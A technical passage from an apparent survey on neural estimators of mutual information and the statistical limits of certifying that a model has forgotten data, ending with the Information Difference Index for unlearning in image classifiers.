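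### Differences of entropies and CLUB

Another approach follows the definition of mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The evaluator trains one model, q(y), to predict Y without seeing Z, and another, q(y|z), to predict it from Z. The difference of entropies is then

estimate = E_P[ln q(y|z)] − E_P[ln q(y)].

On fresh data, an imperfect model assigns lower log-probabilities on average than the true distribution would. Errors in q(y|z) therefore lower the estimate, while errors in q(y) raise it, and the evaluator usually can't tell which effect is larger. If the evaluator assigned a forget-set label by flipping a fair coin, however, H(Y) is exactly 1 bit. Only q(y|z) can then be wrong, so the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information. The usable information that a probe extracts is calculated in the same way.

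A certificate needs a bound from above, and CLUB appears to offer one. Pengyu Cheng and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and the name stands for "contrastive log-ratio upper bound":

I(Y;Z) ≤ E_P[ln p(y|z)] − E_Q[ln p(y|z)].

The mutual information is E_P[ln p(y|z)] minus the average of ln p(y). CLUB replaces ln p(y) with the average of ln p(y|z) over z. Since p(y) is the average of p(y|z) over z, and the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts the same amount or less, so its result is never below the mutual information. In the hospital example, CLUB gives 0.60 bits, which is more than twice the true 0.278 bits but is a valid upper bound.

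The proof requires the true conditional distribution p(y|z). Evaluators seldom know it, so they substitute a trained model q(y|z), and the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Suppose the true probability of a diagnosis is 80% after a high number and 20% after a low one, but the trained model gives 55% and 45%. The estimate is then 0.087 bits, less than a third of the true mutual information. If the model's prediction does not depend on the number, the estimate is zero. In this example, the estimate is too low whenever the model gives a probability between 50% and about 65% after a high number and the complement after a low one.

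In general, the learned version of CLUB is an upper bound only if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close to P as to Q, measured by the divergence from each to that joint distribution. Checking this would require knowing P. However, if a released model adds a known kind of noise to its representations, the evaluator knows how likely each noisy representation is for a given input. CLUB is then a valid upper bound on the information between the input and the noisy representation, apart from sampling error.

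### Which way each error pushes

Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ make a useful test because their mutual information has an exact formula, −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. For ρ = 0.9 it is 1.198 bits. The best critic is, up to a constant,

T = ρ/(1 − ρ²) × [yz − (ρ/2)(y² + z²)].

Weaker critics show how much depends on the form of the network. The table gives the highest Donsker-Varadhan bound that each can reach with unlimited data and perfect training:

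| Form of the critic | Highest bound at ρ = 0.9 (bits) |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of y and z | 0 |
| Multiple of y × z | 0.457 |
| Multiple of y × z, with y² and z² terms | 1.198 |

A critic that can only add the two values gives an estimate of zero, even though the variables are strongly related. More data would not correct the estimate, and repeated runs would give the same result.

Ten independent pairs with the same correlation have ten times as much information. With K = 64, InfoNCE has these limits:

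| Correlation in each of ten pairs | True value (bits) | InfoNCE limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 4.86 | 4.33 |
| 0.9 | 11.98 | 5.98 |

In the last row, NWJ could in principle reach 11.98 bits. But Song and Ermon's theorem implies that its standard deviation with 64 shuffled pairs would be at least 11.5 bits, almost as large as the true value.

When the true mutual information is near zero, the estimate has much less variance, but its standard deviation can still be almost as large as the mutual information itself. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ = 0.1 have 0.0072 bits of mutual information. With a perfect critic, 1,000 real pairs and 1,000 shuffled pairs, the Donsker-Varadhan estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0065 bits, so a single run could easily give an estimate at or below zero.

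Scoring a critic on its own training data is the main source of overestimates, because a large network can memorise which values belong together. If it memorises 64 training pairs of independent continuous variables, InfoNCE will give an estimate of 6 bits on those pairs when the true value is zero. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) tracked estimates during training for 500-dimensional variables with 4 bits of mutual information. On training data, the estimates kept rising, with no visible change as they passed the true value. On held-out data, they rose at first and then collapsed as the critic memorised more.

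| Source of error | Estimators | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or undertrained critic | MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE | Down |
| Ceiling at log K | InfoNCE | Down |
| Too few shuffled pairs | MINE, NWJ | Either way in one run; up on average for MINE |
| Clipping | SMILE | Up at high information |
| Scoring on training data | All | Up |
| Poor model of Y given Z | Difference of entropies, CLUB | Down |

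MINE's estimates are too high on average because the method subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which tends to be lower than the logarithm of the true average.

In a test of forgetting, overestimates of mutual information cause false alarms, and underestimates hide information the model still retains. Scoring the critic on held-out data removes the false alarms caused by memorisation, but it does not correct underestimates from a critic that is too weak or poorly trained. If an evaluator scores a weak critic on its training data, the two errors can partly cancel, giving a plausible but wrong estimate.

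### Testing estimators without a known answer

For photographs or network representations, nobody knows the true mutual information. Song and Ermon therefore proposed checking whether an estimator obeys three rules that mutual information always obeys:

- **Independence.** The estimate is zero for independent variables.
- **Data processing.** Processing a variable does not raise the estimate, and attaching a processed copy to the original leaves it about the same.
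- **Additivity.** Two independent copies of the same pair of variables have twice the information of one.

One study compared InfoNCE, MINE, SMILE and a generative estimator, which uses neural networks to model the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution of each variable alone. The study tested them on images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. One variable was an image, and the other was the same image with only its top rows visible.

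The three estimators with critics gave zero for independent variables, but the generative one did not. In the data-processing test, InfoNCE and SMILE did well on both datasets, while MINE did poorly on the digits and the generative estimator did poorly on the photographs. In the additivity test, the generative estimator was almost perfect, but those with critics failed unless very few rows were visible. With many rows visible, adding a second independent image barely changed their estimates, which should have doubled. Song and Ermon concluded that generative estimators do poorly when mutual information is low, and that estimators with critics do poorly when it is high.

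This is a reason to prefer critics for judging forgetting, where little information should remain. But the tests can't show whether an estimator detects small amounts. An estimator that always returned zero would pass all three, since zero is correct for independent variables, never rises with processing and stays the same when doubled. Song and Ermon acknowledge that passing is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy.

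### Recent results near zero

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven estimators, including one that behaves this way, on images with known mutual information. The researchers chose pairs of class labels with a set amount of mutual information and picked a random image for each label. If each label can be determined from its image, the pairs of images have the same mutual information as the labels.

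Two of the seven methods, KSG and WKL, are older and use distances between neighbouring points instead of a neural network. MINDE-C and MINDE-J train diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators. The table gives the errors, in nats, at the two lowest levels of information. A trained image network first compressed each photograph to 16 numbers.

| Estimator | Digits, true value 0 | Digits, true value 0.5 | Compressed photographs, true value 0 | Compressed photographs, true value 0.5 |
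|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | Too slow | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| KSG | Too slow | Too slow | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL | Too slow | Too slow | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| MINDE-C | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| MINDE-J | Unstable | Unstable | 4.06 | 4.10 |

WKL had no error when the true value was zero, but at every other level its error equalled the true value, up to 2.3 nats. An estimator that always returned zero would have the same errors. On the digits, NWJ also had no error at zero, but it was off by 0.41 nats when the true value was 0.5. An evaluator who gets an estimate of zero therefore needs a second check, such as testing whether the same estimator detects a small amount of information deliberately added to similar data.

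The lowest non-zero level in these image tests is half a nat, or 0.72 bits, which is enough for an attacker to guess a balanced binary secret correctly up to 95% of the time. The benchmark's synthetic tests have no level between 0 and 1 nat. Neither set covers the range from 0.001 to 0.1 bits, where an evaluator would have to decide whether a secret is safe.

Foresti and colleagues found that no estimator was best everywhere. Methods based on neighbouring points did best in low dimensions. The diffusion models were better at estimating large amounts of information but tended to overestimate when samples were few. Critics stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples if the information was low, but failed completely on uncompressed colour photographs. Compressing the photographs made the critics almost perfect, because the image network had kept the class information being tested. When evaluating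 forgetting, compression may discard the traces that the evaluator is looking for, and the estimate would then be low because of the compression.

The test range also limits InfoNCE-anchor, Ryu and colleagues' replacement for InfoNCE. It adds one more answer to the multiple-choice question, that none of the K candidates is the true partner. Ordinary InfoNCE depends only on the candidates' relative scores, so multiplying every e^T by the same number changes nothing. The extra answer has a fixed score, which forces the critic to learn the ratio P/Q itself. The estimate is then the average of the critic's ln(P/Q) over real pairs. This removes the log K ceiling, but the estimate is no longer a lower bound, so a poor critic can make it too high or too low.

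Ryu and colleagues tested InfoNCE-anchor on Gaussian data, handwritten digits and numerical representations of film reviews, with a batch size of 64 and 20 runs per test. It tracked the true mutual information more closely than the other estimators on all three. However, the true values ranged from 2 to 10 bits, so the tests are weak evidence of its accuracy when almost no information remains.

### Error bars and supervised estimators

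Most neural estimators return a single number without a margin of error. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a protocol that adds a margin of error to any estimator with a critic. After each pass through the training data, the evaluator computes the estimate on both the training data and held-out data. The evaluator then reports the training estimate from the pass where the held-out estimate peaks, just before memorisation dominates. The evaluator doesn't report the held-out estimate because it is usually too low.

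The evaluator then repeats the procedure on smaller fractions of the data, from halves down to tenths. If the estimates change in a straight line as the fractions shrink, the evaluator extends the line backwards to predict the result for unlimited data, and uses the scatter to calculate a confidence interval. If the trend curves too much, the evaluator reports that estimation failed.

With 256 samples of 500-dimensional data related through only 10 underlying dimensions, the protocol recovered a true value of 4 bits almost exactly. On noisy handwritten digits, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits against a true value of about 3.3. The protocol also revealed SMILE's upward bias. At a true value of 8 bits, SMILE's estimates became far too high as the sample grew, though a version that adds random noise inside the critic stayed accurate.

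The protocol did much worse when the same 4 bits were spread over 500 underlying dimensions, at 0.008 bits each. InfoNCE stayed far below the true value even with about 100,000 samples, and with fewer it gave almost zero. According to Abdelaleem and colleagues, the number of samples needed just to detect such a relationship grows with the square of the number of underlying dimensions. Unlearning could plausibly leave many faint traces like these instead of one clear one. The straight-line check is meant to catch such failures, but Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that the line can look straight even when the critic is inadequate.

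Their priorities also differ from those of someone checking for forgetting. They stress that the procedure never significantly overestimated the true value, because scientists want to avoid finding relationships that don't exist, and they regard modest underestimates as a minor problem that more data will solve. But an underestimate is the dangerous error for someone evaluating hazardous knowledge. The intervals are also wide for this purpose. The smallest true value among their highlighted examples is 0.18 nats, which they estimated as 0.18 ± 0.03. An interval that wide around zero would still allow 0.03 nats, or 0.043 bits, which is enough for an attacker to guess a balanced binary secret correctly about 62% of the time.

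In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) treated estimation as supervised learning, without bounds or critics. They generated 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions, and trained a network to take a whole dataset as input and estimate its mutual information. A second version outputs quantiles, such as the value that the true mutual information should fall below 95% of the time. Neither version needs training on the evaluator's own data, so an estimate takes less than a thousandth of a second, compared with almost three seconds for MINE.

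With 300 to 500 samples, MIST had an average squared error of 0.28 on types of data it had seen in training, compared with 27 for KSG. On unfamiliar types, the figures were 8.8 and 43. A squared error of 8.8 corresponds to an error of about 3, for true values that ran up to about 40. A few very hard cases raise that average. The median squared error was 0.16, but even that corresponds to an error of 0.4, which is far too large for judging whether a model has forgotten a secret.

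The quantile version comes closest to what a certificate requires, because it gives an upper limit on mutual information. That limit was too low in 4.3% of cases on familiar data and 27.5% on unfamiliar data, even though the unfamiliar datasets came from the same software library as the training data. A language model's representations could differ from the training data much more. Gritsai and colleagues propose detecting such differences by measuring how far a new dataset lies from the training datasets inside the network. This distance predicts larger errors fairly well, but measuring it does not correct them.

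The quantiles also sometimes come out in the wrong order, with a higher quantile having a lower value. This happens mainly when the true mutual information is below 0.05, so the quantiles are least reliable in the range that matters for forgetting. MIST approximately passed Song and Ermon's independence test but failed the tests of data processing and additivity. For data with more than 32 dimensions, Gritsai and colleagues recommend reducing the number of dimensions first. A language model's layers often have thousands of dimensions, and an upper limit on the information in the reduced data would not cover information lost in the reduction.

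## What finite samples can and cannot prove

Some theorems apply to every possible estimator of mutual information. Together they show that it is far easier to prove from samples that information is present than that it is absent. The errors of MINE and InfoNCE do not settle whether anyone can certify forgetting, because better estimators may appear.

### A ceiling on proofs that information is present

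McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied distribution-free lower bounds. These are numbers computed from samples that lie below the true mutual information with high probability, whatever the distribution of the data. Suppose that a method gives a correct lower bound at least 99% of the time for every distribution. Then on any data, with N ≥ 50 samples, its result will be at most

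2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. With a million samples, this ceiling is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. If a model revealed 500 bits about a memorised passage, no such method could prove more than about 47 of them from a million samples. Doubling the sample adds only 2 bits.

The proof relies on values that are unlikely to appear twice in a sample. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. McAllester and Stratos take any distribution, keep its kN² most likely values, where k is a constant, and spread the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. N samples will rarely contain any of these rarer values twice, just as two people in a small group rarely share a birthday, so the samples look the same before and after the change. But the altered distribution has only 2kN² values, so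 its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), which is 2 ln N + ln(2k). A method that often gave a lower bound above this limit on the original data would also do so on the altered data, where the bound would be wrong. Setting k to 34 gives the stated probabilities and makes ln(2k) about 4.2, which is below the constant of 5 in the theorem.

A related argument limits lower bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P and Q to ln N, even if the evaluator knows P exactly and needs samples only from Q. It compares Q with a mixture that differs from it very slightly:

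Q′ = (1 − 1/N) × Q + (1/N) × P.

The mixture Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the ratio P/Q′ is never above N and the divergence of P from Q′ is at most ln N. N samples from Q′ have at least a 25% chance of containing nothing from P, in which case they look exactly like samples from Q. If a method is wrong at most 1% of the time on Q′, its estimate can therefore exceed ln N at most 4% of the time on Q. With a million samples, ln N is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for an evaluator that has only samples from both distributions.

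The ceiling appeared to contradict a formula by Belghazi and colleagues for the number of samples MINE needs, which grows roughly with the cube of M when the critic's scores lie between −M and M. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average. The sample size it requires grows with the square of the range of the averaged values. The formula's proof used the range of the scores T, but MINE averages e^T. If M is 10, T has a range of 20 and e^T has a range of about 22,000, so using the correct range raises the sample size needed for the same error in the average about 1.2 million-fold. The corrected requirement grows exponentially with M.

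Even a correct formula would not have given a certificate, because it concerned only the distance between MINE's estimate and the best value its family of critics could reach. That value may be far below the true mutual information. MINE's estimate eventually approaches the true value, but Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020) point out in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* that the number of samples this takes depends on the unknown distribution. An evaluator therefore can't tell when the sample is large enough.

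Estimates without a guarantee can exceed the ceiling and still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested a difference-of-entropies estimator on 128-dimensional Gaussian data with 106.3 nats of mutual information, and it gave 104.2. InfoNCE gave 4.85, the logarithm of its batch size. On pairs of related news articles, the difference-of-entropies estimator gave about 120 bits. On shuffled article pairs, where the true value should be about zero, it gave −2.38 bits. They take this as evidence that the estimator can handle small values. In a test of whether a model has forgotten a binary label, however, an error of 2.38 bits would be more than twice the 1 bit that the label can contain.

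### Why the ceiling hardly matters for forgetting

The theorem limits how much information an evaluator can prove is present. A forget-set label or a yes-or-no secret holds at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, while the theorem's limit is already 12.8 nats at 50 samples. This limit therefore can't explain a low estimate for a binary label or stop an evaluator from proving that unlearning failed.

Such a proof can be simple. In the hospital example, suppose an evaluator decides in advance to guess "diagnosis" whenever the model's number is high, and is right for 800 of 1,000 new patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true accuracy is at least 76.1% with 95% confidence. Fano's inequality then gives at least 1 − h(0.239), or 0.21 bits, of mutual information. The true value is 0.278 bits. The proof assumes only that the patients are independent samples from the population of interest.

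The form of the ceiling also depends on how dependence is measured. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the theorem to a broad family of divergences and bases the ceiling for each on the largest value it can reach when the variables have a given number of possible values. With M values, the maximum for Kullback-Leibler divergence is ln M, which grows without limit as M increases. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, has a maximum of 1 − 1/M. This soon approaches 1, the largest possible distance for any M, so the ceiling hardly restricts it.

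A certificate of forgetting needs a bound from above. For a fair binary label,

I(Y;Z) = 1 − H(Y|Z),

so the evaluator has to prove that nearly a full bit of uncertainty about Y remains after seeing Z. Testing a predictor can't prove this, because a better predictor might leave less uncertainty. McAllester and Stratos make a similar point about entropy in general. Nobody can exclude the possibility of a superintelligent model that predicts the data much better than any existing one, and a lower bound on entropy would amount to a proof that no such model exists.

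### The random-labelling argument

When representations never repeat, no useful upper bound on mutual information holds for every distribution. The following derivation shows this by comparing a clean model with one in which an arbitrary, extremely detailed rule determines the label.

1. For the clean model, a fresh toss of a fair coin decides the label of each sample. The representation reveals nothing about it, so the mutual information is zero.
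2. For the other model, someone divides the space of representations into a huge number of tiny cells and tosses a coin once for each cell. The result fixes the label of every representation in that cell. Anyone who knows the rule can read the label from the representation, so the mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit.
3. An evaluator draws N samples. If no two fall in the same cell, every label comes from a separate coin toss in both cases. Averaged over all possible rules, the samples therefore have the same distribution as those from the clean model.
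4. A valid 95% upper bound must be at least the true value, almost 1 bit, in 95% of samples under every rule. It must therefore be this high about 95% of the time for the clean model too.

Such a bound is valid but useless. More samples help only once some of them fall in the same cell, and the cells can be made small enough that this is unlikely. For instance, the signs of 50 numbers in a representation define 2^50 cells. If these are equally likely, a million samples have about a 0.04% chance of containing two from the same cell.

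The argument also works when some information is visible. If each label appears to have an 80% or 20% probability, the rule can use coins with those probabilities, and the samples will again look the same. A valid upper bound must still be close to the label's full entropy.

Pichler and colleagues published a closely related proof for labels with any finite number of values. It covers any estimator that approaches zero on independent data as the sample grows. They show that, for every large enough sample size, some labelling rule makes the estimator return almost zero with high probability, even though the representation fully determines the label. The estimate would then wrongly suggest that the model had forgotten the label.

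Labels assigned by coin toss can occur in practice, because a developer can toss a coin for each record to decide whether it goes into the forget set. If a language model's representations identify the records, anyone with the list of results can look up each record's label. The mutual information between representations and labels is then 1 bit, even for a model that never saw any of the records.

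An attacker who has only the evaluator's samples can't learn the rule either, so high mutual information doesn't always mean high risk. But an attacker may also have the list of results, a copy of the model from before unlearning, or a better way of reading representations. The evaluator can't use the samples to rule out such an attacker.

### One-sided inference

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) explains this kind of asymmetry for many statistical quantities. One example is the number of modes, or peaks, in a distribution. Data can show with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three, because a fourth peak could hold so little probability that a sample would be unlikely to include any points from it.

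Donoho's procedure takes all the distributions close enough to the observed data to be plausible and finds the smallest value of the quantity being estimated among them. If this set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the smallest value is a valid 95% lower bound. The same procedure can give a lower bound on mutual information. The largest value is not a useful upper bound, because the set also contains distributions in which a detailed rule determines every label.

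When both variables are continuous, the label's entropy no longer limits the mutual information. Pichler and colleagues construct two variables that are independent except in very rare cases, when they agree to a very large number of decimal places. These cases can add any amount of mutual information and still be too rare to appear in the sample. But hiding 1 nat from a million samples with 97.5% probability would require agreement to about 17 million decimal places. Computers store a network's numbers with far less precision, so this example matters little in practice. The random-labelling argument doesn't require such precision, only representations that rarely repeat.

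The same obstacle limits predictions of individual labels. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability that a new case's label is 1, given its features. The intervals must be valid for every distribution, but only on average over new cases. Barber proved that when features never repeat, more data cannot reduce the average width of these intervals below a certain minimum. If every label is a fair coin toss, a 95% interval must have an average width of at least 0.95, which is almost the full range from 0 to 1. When the true probabilities are always 20% or 80%, as in the hospital example, the minimum is 0.875.

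The minimum is much smaller for labels that are almost certain. If every label has a 1% probability of being 1, the minimum is only 0.1. Barber gives a procedure that approaches it if the data allow accurate estimates of the probabilities. An evaluator can therefore confirm that labels are predictable but not that they are unpredictable, which forgetting requires.

Repeated values make narrower intervals possible. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) places the threshold near n² possible feature values, where n is the sample size. Intervals can't become narrow if the features have far more possible values than that, but they can if the features have far fewer. For a million samples, the threshold is about 10^12 values, or 2^40.

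A significance test doesn't avoid the problem. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (Berrett and Samworth, 2017) estimates mutual information from distances between neighbouring points, then repeats the estimate many times after shuffling the pairs. The test reports dependence only if the original estimate is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate without assumptions about the distribution's shape.

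Their guarantee of detecting dependence needs much stronger assumptions. When the evaluator knows one variable's distribution, the theory requires densities with roughly more derivatives than half the number of dimensions, which means more than 2,048 derivatives for 4,096 dimensions. So when such a test finds nothing in a model's representations, the theory gives no useful limit on the chance that the test missed a dependence.

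### How many samples a finite alphabet needs

If each variable has a limited number of possible values, called its alphabet, values eventually repeat and an upper bound becomes possible. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many samples it takes to tell zero mutual information from at least ε. The test must be right at least two-thirds of the time in both cases, and repeating it raises that probability. If one variable has d_A values and the other has d_C, with d_A at least as large as d_C, the required number is the smaller of

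d_A^(3/4) × d_C^(1/4) / ε and d_A^(2/3) × d_C^(1/3) / ε^(4/3),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, no method can succeed with fewer samples on every distribution.

Suppose that an evaluator reduces each representation to the signs of 40 of its numbers, which gives d_A = 2^40, and compares them with a binary label, so d_C = 2. With ε = 0.01, the first expression gives about 1.3 × 10^11. The second is 2^27 × 464, or about 6.2 × 10^10. The test would therefore need about 62 billion samples, before constants and logarithms. Smaller alphabets need far fewer:

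| Signs kept | Possible values | Samples for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.9 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 610 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 62 billion |

With 40 signs, tightening ε to 0.001 raises the number of samples required to about 1.3 trillion. A language model's layer can have thousands of numbers, each with many more than two possible values, so a whole representation cannot be tested this way.

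Either test result also counts as correct if the true mutual information is above zero but below ε. This matters when the target is a retrained model's level of mutual information, because the evaluator then has to estimate how much information remains, which is harder than testing for zero.

Jiao, Venkat and colleagues showed in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) that estimating mutual information between two variables with d values each takes about d²/ln d samples. Calculating it directly from the observed frequencies can take about d². Seyfried and colleagues' requirement for testing grows only in proportion to d when both variables have d values. With a million values each, and ignoring constants and the tolerance, testing takes a million samples and estimation takes about 72 billion.

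Prior knowledge of the distribution can reduce the number of samples needed to test independence. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens, 2026) presents a test that combines samples with a prediction of the joint distribution, for example from historical data or a generative model. The user states how accurate the prediction should be. If it is less accurate than that, the test may return no answer, but any answer it does return is correct with high probability, however poor the prediction.

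Dependence is measured here by total variation distance. For a balanced binary secret, a distance of 0.05 roughly corresponds to an attacker who is right 55% of the time. For a variable with 2^40 possible values and a binary label, detecting that distance takes about 7 billion samples without a useful prediction, about 700 million with a prediction within 0.001 of the truth, and about 600 million even with a perfect prediction. These figures leave out constant factors. In the hardest cases, samples provide no information about dependence among rare values until one of those values repeats.

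### Assumptions that allow an upper bound

Any useful certificate for a large representation therefore needs assumptions about the data or the model. Pichler and colleagues stress that samples can't confirm the regularity assumptions that make a guarantee possible. Developers can support some of the necessary assumptions with facts about how they built the system, but others are hard to justify.

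If the system releases only one of a few possible answers, ordinary statistics can give a certificate. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) converts a limit on the error in the observed frequencies into a limit on the error in mutual information. Suppose a model answers only yes or no, and an evaluator compares 10,000 independent answers with a binary secret and finds all four combinations equally common. With 95% confidence, the absolute differences between the observed and true probabilities add up to at most 0.034, so the mutual information is at most about 0.0008 bits.

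This is an excellent certificate for what the model releases in one answer, but it doesn't cover repeated questions, access to the weights, or a detailed representation that the evaluator reduced to yes or no only for the measurement.

An evaluator may assume that the probability density is smooth, meaning that it changes only gradually between nearby representations. Pichler and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for densities that have a known maximum slope and lie within a known, bounded region. If either condition is removed, the error can again be unlimited. Their method divides each of K dimensions into M steps and counts the samples in each of the resulting M^K cells. The bound is tight only when there are many more samples than cells, and ten dimensions with ten steps each give 10 billion cells. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept.

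Other smooth methods also converge slowly in high dimensions. Barber notes that if label probabilities have a limited slope, the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, halving the error would take 2^4098 times as many samples. If the data actually lie on a ten-dimensional surface, halving it takes about 4,000 times as many, but the evaluator would have to justify assuming both the surface and the maximum slope. Smoothness is a doubtful assumption for an internal representation, because later layers can turn small differences into large ones.

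According to Pichler and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise limits how steep the density can be, so the noise proposed by Goldfeld and colleagues provides the smoothness that a bound requires. Developers can verify the smoothness assumption because they add the noise themselves, but the noise has to remain in the released system.

An evaluator can also limit the certificate to information that a chosen family of probes can use. This approach requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

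### A worked bound for linear probes

Suppose that a representation has 4,096 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and that a fair coin decides a binary label. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Let the family contain every such probe whose probabilities stay between 1% and 99% for all possible representations, so the absolute values of the weights and the constant add up to at most 4.6.

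The error limit from Xu and colleagues is an example of uniform convergence, meaning that it covers the gap between sample and population performance for all the probes at once. It applies in both directions. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

4R + 2B × √(2 ln 40 / n),

where B is the largest absolute value of the log-probabilities and R is the family's Rademacher complexity. That complexity measures how well the family can fit random labels. For these probes, B is 4.6 and R is at most

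4.6 × √(2 ln 8,194 / n), or about 19.5/√n.

The 8,194 comes from 4,096 weights and one constant, each of which can be positive or negative. Together, the two terms limit the error to about 103/√n nats, or 149/√n bits, for n samples. With a million samples, the limit is 0.15 bits, and reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 220 million samples.

A certificate needs protection only against underestimates, and a simpler derivation then gives a much smaller margin. Consider the probe in the family that performs best on the whole population. Nobody knows which one it is, but it doesn't depend on the sample. When the evaluator trains a probe to fit the sample as well as possible, the trained probe fits at least as well as this one. The usable information measured on the training data can therefore be too low only if the population's best probe happens to do unusually badly on the sample. Hoeffding's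 inequality limits that risk for a single probe, with no penalty for the size of the family:

| Samples | Margin from uniform convergence (bits) | Margin against underestimates only (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.081 |
| 1 million | 0.15 | 0.0081 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.00081 |

The evaluator must add the smaller margin to the result on the training data, not to a held-out result. Memorisation raises the training result, which is safe for an upper bound. For a clean model with a million samples, standard theory predicts that fitting 4,096 weights to random labels produces about 0.003 bits of apparent information. Adding the margin of 0.008 bits gives an upper confidence bound of about 0.011 bits, which is a valid certificate for this family.

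The same calculation shows why a large neural network can't replace the linear probe. If the network can memorise every label in the sample, its estimate on the training data will be a full bit, so the upper bound will be at least 1 bit. If training stops before the network reaches the best fit, the upper bound is no longer valid.

The linear certificate also rules out only some kinds of remaining information. The limit on the weights lets a probe rely heavily on one number, but a probe that used all 4,096 equally could give each a weight of only about 0.001. It might extract almost nothing from a faint trace spread across the whole layer. Raising the limit would cover more of these traces, but it would also increase the margin and require more samples. No linear probe can detect a label arranged like Ravfogel and colleagues' four clusters, however many samples the evaluator collects.

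## Measuring forgetting in image classifiers with the Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues' Information Difference Index uses neural estimates of mutual information to score how much the layers of an unlearned image classifier still reveal about which images it should have forgotten. A score of 0 means the classifier matches a retrained model, and 1 means it matches the original. The index has no upper confidence bound, so it can't certify forgetting. But researchers have since tested several of the same unlearning methods in other ways, so their results can be used to check what the scores mean.

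### Forgetting by changing one layer

Jeon and colleagues began with a deliberately superficial method, which they call head distillation. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and chose one class for it to forget. They froze every layer except the last, the "head", which turns the internal representation into a score for each class. Then they trained the head to copy the original model's outputs, but with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. Head distillation took 6.2 seconds, while retraining from scratch took more than two and a half hours.

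After head distillation, the model got every forgotten image wrong, as a retrained model does. Its test accuracy was 95.22%, against 95.64% for the retrained model. A membership inference attack flagged 2.05% of the forgotten images as training data, compared with 10.64% for the retrained model. Five published unlearning methods all ended up further from that 10.64%, and only one of them came closer than head distillation to the retrained model's predicted probabilities. But head distillation left every layer before the head unchanged, so it removed no information from those layers.

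The next experiment tested whether other unlearned models had the same weakness. Jeon and colleagues gave each model a new head with random weights, froze the other layers, and trained the head on a random 2% of the original training data (1,000 images, about 100 of them from the forgotten class). With their new heads, the retrained model recognised at most 41% of test images from the forgotten class, while models treated with random labelling, SALUN or Bad-T recognised more than 82%. Random labelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, SALUN does the same but changes only the weights that matter most to that set, and Bad-T trains the model to imitate an incompetent one.

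The same 1,000 images were enough to recover the class from the models produced by the three methods, but not from the retrained model. This is strong evidence that the three methods left information behind, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of mutual information.

### How the index works

The index uses the mutual information between a layer's representation of an image and its forget-set label. The calculation has five steps:

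1. Choose a block of layers, freeze the network up to that point, and feed in images from both the forget set and the retain set.
2. Build a critic from the rest of the network. The remaining blocks keep their design but start again from random weights, and an extra linear layer converts their output into a list of numbers. Two more lists, also trainable, stand for "forget" and "retain". The critic's score for an image and a label is the dot product of their lists.
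3. Train the critic to raise the InfoNCE estimate.
4. Repeat this for each chosen block and add up the estimates. Do the same for the original and retrained models.
5. Put the three sums into the formula

index = (S_unlearned − S_retrained) / (S_original − S_retrained),

where S is a model's sum over blocks.

Suppose that the last two blocks give these estimates, in bits:

| Model | Second-last block | Last block | Sum |
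|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Unlearned | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Retrained | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The index is (0.76 − 0.72) / (0.82 − 0.72) = 0.4, so the unlearned model has closed 60% of the gap between the original and retrained models.

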